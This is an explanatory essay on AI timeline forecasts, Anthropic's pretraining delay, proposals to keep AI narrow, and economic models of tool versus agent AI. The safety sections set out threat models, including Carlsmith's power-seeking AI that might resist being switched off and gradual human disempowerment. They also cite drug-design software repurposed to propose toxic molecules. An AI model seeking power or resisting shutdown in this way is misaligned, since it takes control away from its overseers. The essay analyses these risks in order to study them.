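Forecasters have begun to treat coding agents as one of their main sources of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when a leading laboratory would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had progressed faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group added two more indicators, how much AI speeds up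 programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

METR's assessment led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI by itself was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. The group's members all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

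They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Most of the methods start from Anthropic's recent data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, several of the dates would move later together.

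The short gap between the two milestones also depends on progress in AI research carrying over to other fields. A superhuman AI researcher is superhuman in only one field, but Lifland and colleagues expect it to produce broader systems soon afterward. Someone who thinks other fields will require long experience in the real world therefore has more reason to doubt the second date than the first.

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Such a large gap, 69 years, from a change of wording suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before coding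 agents were much use. But the survey covered a far wider range of researchers than a group of forecasters who work closely together, and many respondents knew from their own fields how long the last difficulties can take to resolve.

### A delay chosen for safety

Anthropic has also held back out of concern for safety, rather than because it was content with its profits. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his disclosure. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect it better against theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

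Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the announcement came in the second of two essays calling for slower AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. A month before the essay, Mowshowitz read the filing as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

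Modeling by the AI Futures Project suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Six weeks sounds like a lot because, as Amodei notes, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect is so small because research continues in the meantime. If better methods make training four times as efficient each year, a model that starts training six weeks late can use methods that are about 17% more efficient. The model is therefore stronger than it would have been, which makes up for much of the delay. The main loss is that researchers must use the older model for six more weeks.

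Temporarily keeping new models out of AI research has a larger effect, because it slows AI's role in improving AI. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for this research. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this practice would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

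In the square-root example, a laboratory that moves a fifth of its researchers to other work, without gaining more computing or better tools in return, needs about 43 more days to make a year's progress. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. This is more likely to slow the company down than moving them to a coding product, because they won't bring in revenue to pay for more computers.

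## Proposals to stay with narrow systems, and their effect on risk

Anthropic's training delay lasted a matter of weeks, but other people want AI companies to sell limited systems and hold off on building AGI for much longer. Profits from limited AI could help such a plan, because a company that already earns good money gives up less by agreeing to it. However, three prominent proposals of this kind would restrict different things, and only Microsoft's is mainly a proposal to build narrow systems.

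### What each proposal would restrict

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. He considers systems with only two of these properties much easier to manage. His proposal would allow a self-driving car that acts alone but only drives, a personal assistant that does many things alone but isn't very intelligent, and a highly intelligent adviser that covers every subject but can't act by itself.

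Aguirre's main tool is liability law. If a system combined all three properties, its developer would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could show carelessness, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. The developer could avoid this liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre also proposes a hard cap on computing of 10^27 operations for everything that goes into a model's output, and 10^20 operations a second while it runs. When he wrote, no company had trained a model with that much computing. He thinks governments could enforce the cap because only a few companies make the necessary chips, which could carry locks like those that disable a stolen phone.

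Aguirre concedes that the properties are hard to keep separate. A customer could make the brilliant adviser autonomous by connecting it to a program that carries out its advice. Generality is harder to add, since no extra program will make a driving system competent in medicine. But a product like Fin already runs on a general model, so only permissions and instructions keep it narrow.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, proposes limiting the breadth and autonomy of AI systems but not their capability. He wants systems that far outperform people in a field such as medicine or clean energy, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He expects them to be easier to control than one system that does everything. However, he sets no thresholds, so an outsider couldn't check whether a product complies. One of his examples, a companion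 that helps anyone learn, act and be productive, is hard to call narrow.

His medical example, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, is narrower. It correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors who weren't allowed to consult colleagues or reference books managed about 20%. But Microsoft's best evidence for specialized superintelligence still came from a general model, since MAI-DxO guides a general language model through the steps of a diagnosis and got its best result with OpenAI's o3.

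The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio would restrict an AI's agency, meaning its pursuit of goals in the world, but not its breadth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The paper mentions narrow knowledge as a separate way to make an AI safer. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, aims to separate understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" from any preference about what happens.

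In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor trained mostly on records of who claimed what. Software creates these records from the training text, so "the earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote, on this date, that the earth is flat". The predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the records, so it treats a lie as evidence to explain instead of behavior to copy. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after it answers, so training doesn't push it to steer events. When the system is in use, a separate program has the predictor estimate how much an answer or action would raise the risk of particular harms, and withholds anything above a set limit.

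| Proposal | Breadth | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Free, unless autonomy and intelligence are both high | Free, unless breadth and intelligence are both high | Capped through computing |
| Humanist superintelligence | Mostly one field at a time | Restricted, at no stated level | Superhuman |
| Scientist AI | Unlimited | No goals in the predictor; separate code takes any actions | Unlimited |

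### What the proposers have done since

Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), published the same day as his essay, described the new effort as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race with its own frontier models. According to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), his team's main focus by February 2026 was medicine, but he was also pushing to make Microsoft self-sufficient in AI. A company can do both if it limits what it sells but not what it develops. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster than his, and that solving this will take cooperation among companies and governments.

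LawZero has stayed closer to its plan, with far less money. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* That sum would have covered about two days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs that year. In July 2026, LawZero's researchers proved that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favors them.

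Suppose a disaster requires 20 independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance. The chance of all 20 is one in 10^20. But if a single hidden flaw could cause all the errors, the chance might be as high as one in ten. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that such coordinated errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve, but they don't give a finished method, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

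Their guarantee covers only the predictor, which other people could build into an agent. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of LawZero's current research. Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. If he is right, LawZero will have found a safer way to build agents, but it will not have shown that the world can do without them. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible" in 2025.

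Aguirre's plan depends on governments, so he has mostly campaigned. *Control Inversion*, another of his essays, announced on the website Keep the Future Human, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, published a statement that Bengio signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

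China is applying AI widely while also researching general systems, although some people see it as having already chosen practical AI over AGI. Its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government, with intelligent devices and agents reaching 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy gives the developers of general models more customers, and it calls for research on the basic design of foundation models. DeepSeek states that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

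### How much growth would the world give up?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers, and people can add more agents by buying more computers. Output in each world is:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

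Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If agents doubled the effective workforce, output would rise by 57% (a factor of 2^0.65) even without new machines or ideas.

Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also do research themselves, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

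| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size of economy in 2045 (no further AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger. In about 2% of runs it is slightly smaller, because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

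The comparison also makes tools look worse than they probably are. In the equation for Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers, so a program that helped an accountant do twice as much work would add nothing to output. If tools made every worker 20% more productive over the 20 years, annual growth would rise by roughly 0.6 percentage points, three times the gain that Sytsma finds. Aguirre is much more optimistic about tools and thinks the world might lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence, partly because people have barely begun to use the AI they have.

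Tool World is also stricter than any of the three proposals. Sytsma describes its systems as narrow, but the equations actually restrict autonomy. A robotaxi replaces a driver, so Tool World would exclude it, though Aguirre would allow it. Aguirre's plan should therefore give up less growth than the gap between the two worlds.

Sytsma describes a best case for Agent World, in which developers have made the agents safe and displaced workers adjust smoothly. He doesn't model who receives the extra income, but he warns that inequality could become extreme if a few companies own the agents, even as output soars. Aguirre cites work by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators that suggests how this could happen. In that work, wages at first rise with productivity as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse once it can do nearly all of them. Workers might therefore be better off in a world of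 tools, even if it is poorer overall, although the owners of AI would do far better in Agent World.

### The incentive to break ranks

Sytsma estimates that for Tool World to be as attractive as Agent World, it would need benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output. The lower figure applies to a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this range fairly low if the danger is human extinction. He looks only as far as 2045, though, and choosing Tool World would mean a larger economic sacrifice if the two economies kept diverging after that.

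His model has only one economy, so it can't show directly what happens when some countries hold back and others don't. But it suggests how tempting it could be to build agents. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output would gain 2.2 years of its own output by building them, but would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses 100 years of output. The country's own expected loss is one year of output, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to the whole world is four years of that country's output, nearly twice the country's gain. If four such countries all reasoned this way, all four could end up worse off.

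A company bears an even smaller share of the harm. Aguirre's liability rule would make it bear more, but a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage. Aguirre agrees that liability can't prevent disasters on this scale and wants licensing to take over as governments set it up.

Small violations would add much less to economic growth than large ones. In Sytsma's simulations, economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce grow only slightly faster than Tool World. By 2045, economies in which agents do at least 90% of research grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. These figures depend on speculative assumptions, but they suggest that the main temptation would be to automate research almost completely. That takes enormous computing power, which inspectors should find easier to notice than a company selling an assistant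 that is slightly more independent than allowed.

### Are narrow systems safer?

The best safety argument for narrow systems is that they lack the knowledge of the world needed to seek power. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries most about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they are strategically aware, meaning that their model of the world is good enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system like this might resist being switched off even if nobody had designed it to. AlphaGo also makes plans, but its model of the world contains only a Go board, so it can't plan to gain power over people.

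Carlsmith thinks companies will have strong incentives to build the more dangerous kind of system, mainly because planning is so useful. Running a business or a series of experiments requires choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations. Training a broadly capable planner and then adapting it may also be the cheapest way to automate jobs for which there is little data. Finally, planning could appear in a system whose developers didn't intend it.

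He allows that systems without strategic planning may matter more. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require such planning, specialization has advantages, and fear of the risks may steer companies away from building planning systems. He also points out that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine needs for a task. He would find it a substantial comfort if planning systems turned out not to be especially useful.

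Events since 2021 have made that view less reassuring. Coding agents that work for hours have to plan, and customers pay well for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be effective tends to make it act more like an agent, and that companies want agents because it "makes business sense". Gwern makes a similar economic case for agents.

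Giving an AI product a narrow job also no longer ensures that its model has learned only about that job. Carlsmith noted that training a system on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it from learning about its own situation. A language model that handles refunds, for example, has learned from a great deal of text about companies, computers and people's fear of AI. AlphaGo's kind of safety applies to systems that developers train narrowly, and much less to general models that companies use for narrow tasks.

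Narrow systems can also plan when combined. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's work with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their profits, a third judges whether people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combination pursues profit even though no single program does. People can check the work between steps, which is an advantage over a single system, though a company in a hurry may skip these checks. Scientist AI could serve as the predictor, so a guarantee about it alone doesn't make the whole combination safe.

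Some narrow systems are dangerous because of their subject, even if they do no planning. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set their own drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making such chemicals is a major obstacle, but software with no goals or general knowledge could still be useful to a poisoner.

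A cap on computing would do little about this danger. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used only a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a common estimate, AlphaFold used about one five-millionth of what his cap would allow. He suggests that governments should put an expert virology system under stricter licensing even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is sensible, but regulators would have to consider a system's expertise as well as its breadth.

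People could also lose control without any single dangerous system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that gets most of its taxes from a few AI companies may come to care more about those companies than about voters, as some oil states do with oil and their citizens. Each replacement can make sense by itself, because a bank that kept slower human staff would lose customers and a ministry that did so would cost more to run.

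Narrowness offers little protection against this, because Drexler's collection of separate services could replace people as thoroughly as one general agent. People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these could be weaker means of objecting by the time people needed them, because AI would also influence what people read and how laws are made. Their argument is convincing only if AI replaces most human work. The problem is much smaller if robotaxis and refund agents are common but plenty of other jobs remain. People are then protected because others still need their work, and that same need slows growth in Sytsma's Tool World.

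### Does delay reduce risk?

If narrow systems only postpone AGI, their value for safety depends on how long the delay is and how people use it. Sytsma estimates that having agents that can multiply one year sooner is worth about 60% of annual output, or about 5% a month. A year's delay should cost roughly as much. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of output, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.6 percentage points. In 2022, Carlsmith updated his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10%. At 10%, the delay would have to remove about 6% of the risk.

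A one-year ban on training may not delay AGI by a year. Suppose the largest training run would normally use four times as much computing each year, reaching 64 times today's level after three years. Governments ban runs larger than today's for those three years, but companies keep buying chips at the usual rate. When the ban ends, a developer can go straight to 64 times today's level. The ban has caused almost no delay, and the world has missed the chance to learn from the models in between. If the ban also slowed the growth in chips to a doubling each year, developers would have only eight times today's computing when it ended. They would need another year and a half at the usual rate to reach 64 times, so the three-year ban would have caused a delay of a year and a half.

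Successful narrow products make this problem worse because they give companies a reason to keep building data centers during the ban, and their users supply data that could later train a general system. Aguirre expects smaller models to need huge amounts of specialized hardware even under his caps.

His chip locks are meant to prevent this. One kind would let each chip exchange data only with a short list of others, so that a company couldn't pool thousands of chips bought for narrow products into one very large training run. Another would require a new license after a certain amount of computing. If the locks worked, chips could accumulate without becoming available for AGI.

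Better methods would still weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved as fast, the cap would have to fall from 10^27 operations to about 10^25 within five years to keep the same limit on capability. In the same study, the cost of a given amount of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year. Together, these trends would cut the price of a forbidden training run from $1 billion to about $1.7 million in five years, and governments would have far more potential violators to watch. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and defends them as a way to gain time.

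The delay from a ban is most useful if someone uses it to develop a safer design. A ban would slow some safety research, which needs the most capable models to study, but LawZero's main problem is that other companies may build powerful agents before its predictor is ready. Wiblin mentions critics of Scientist AI who raise this objection, and a few extra years would do much to address it.
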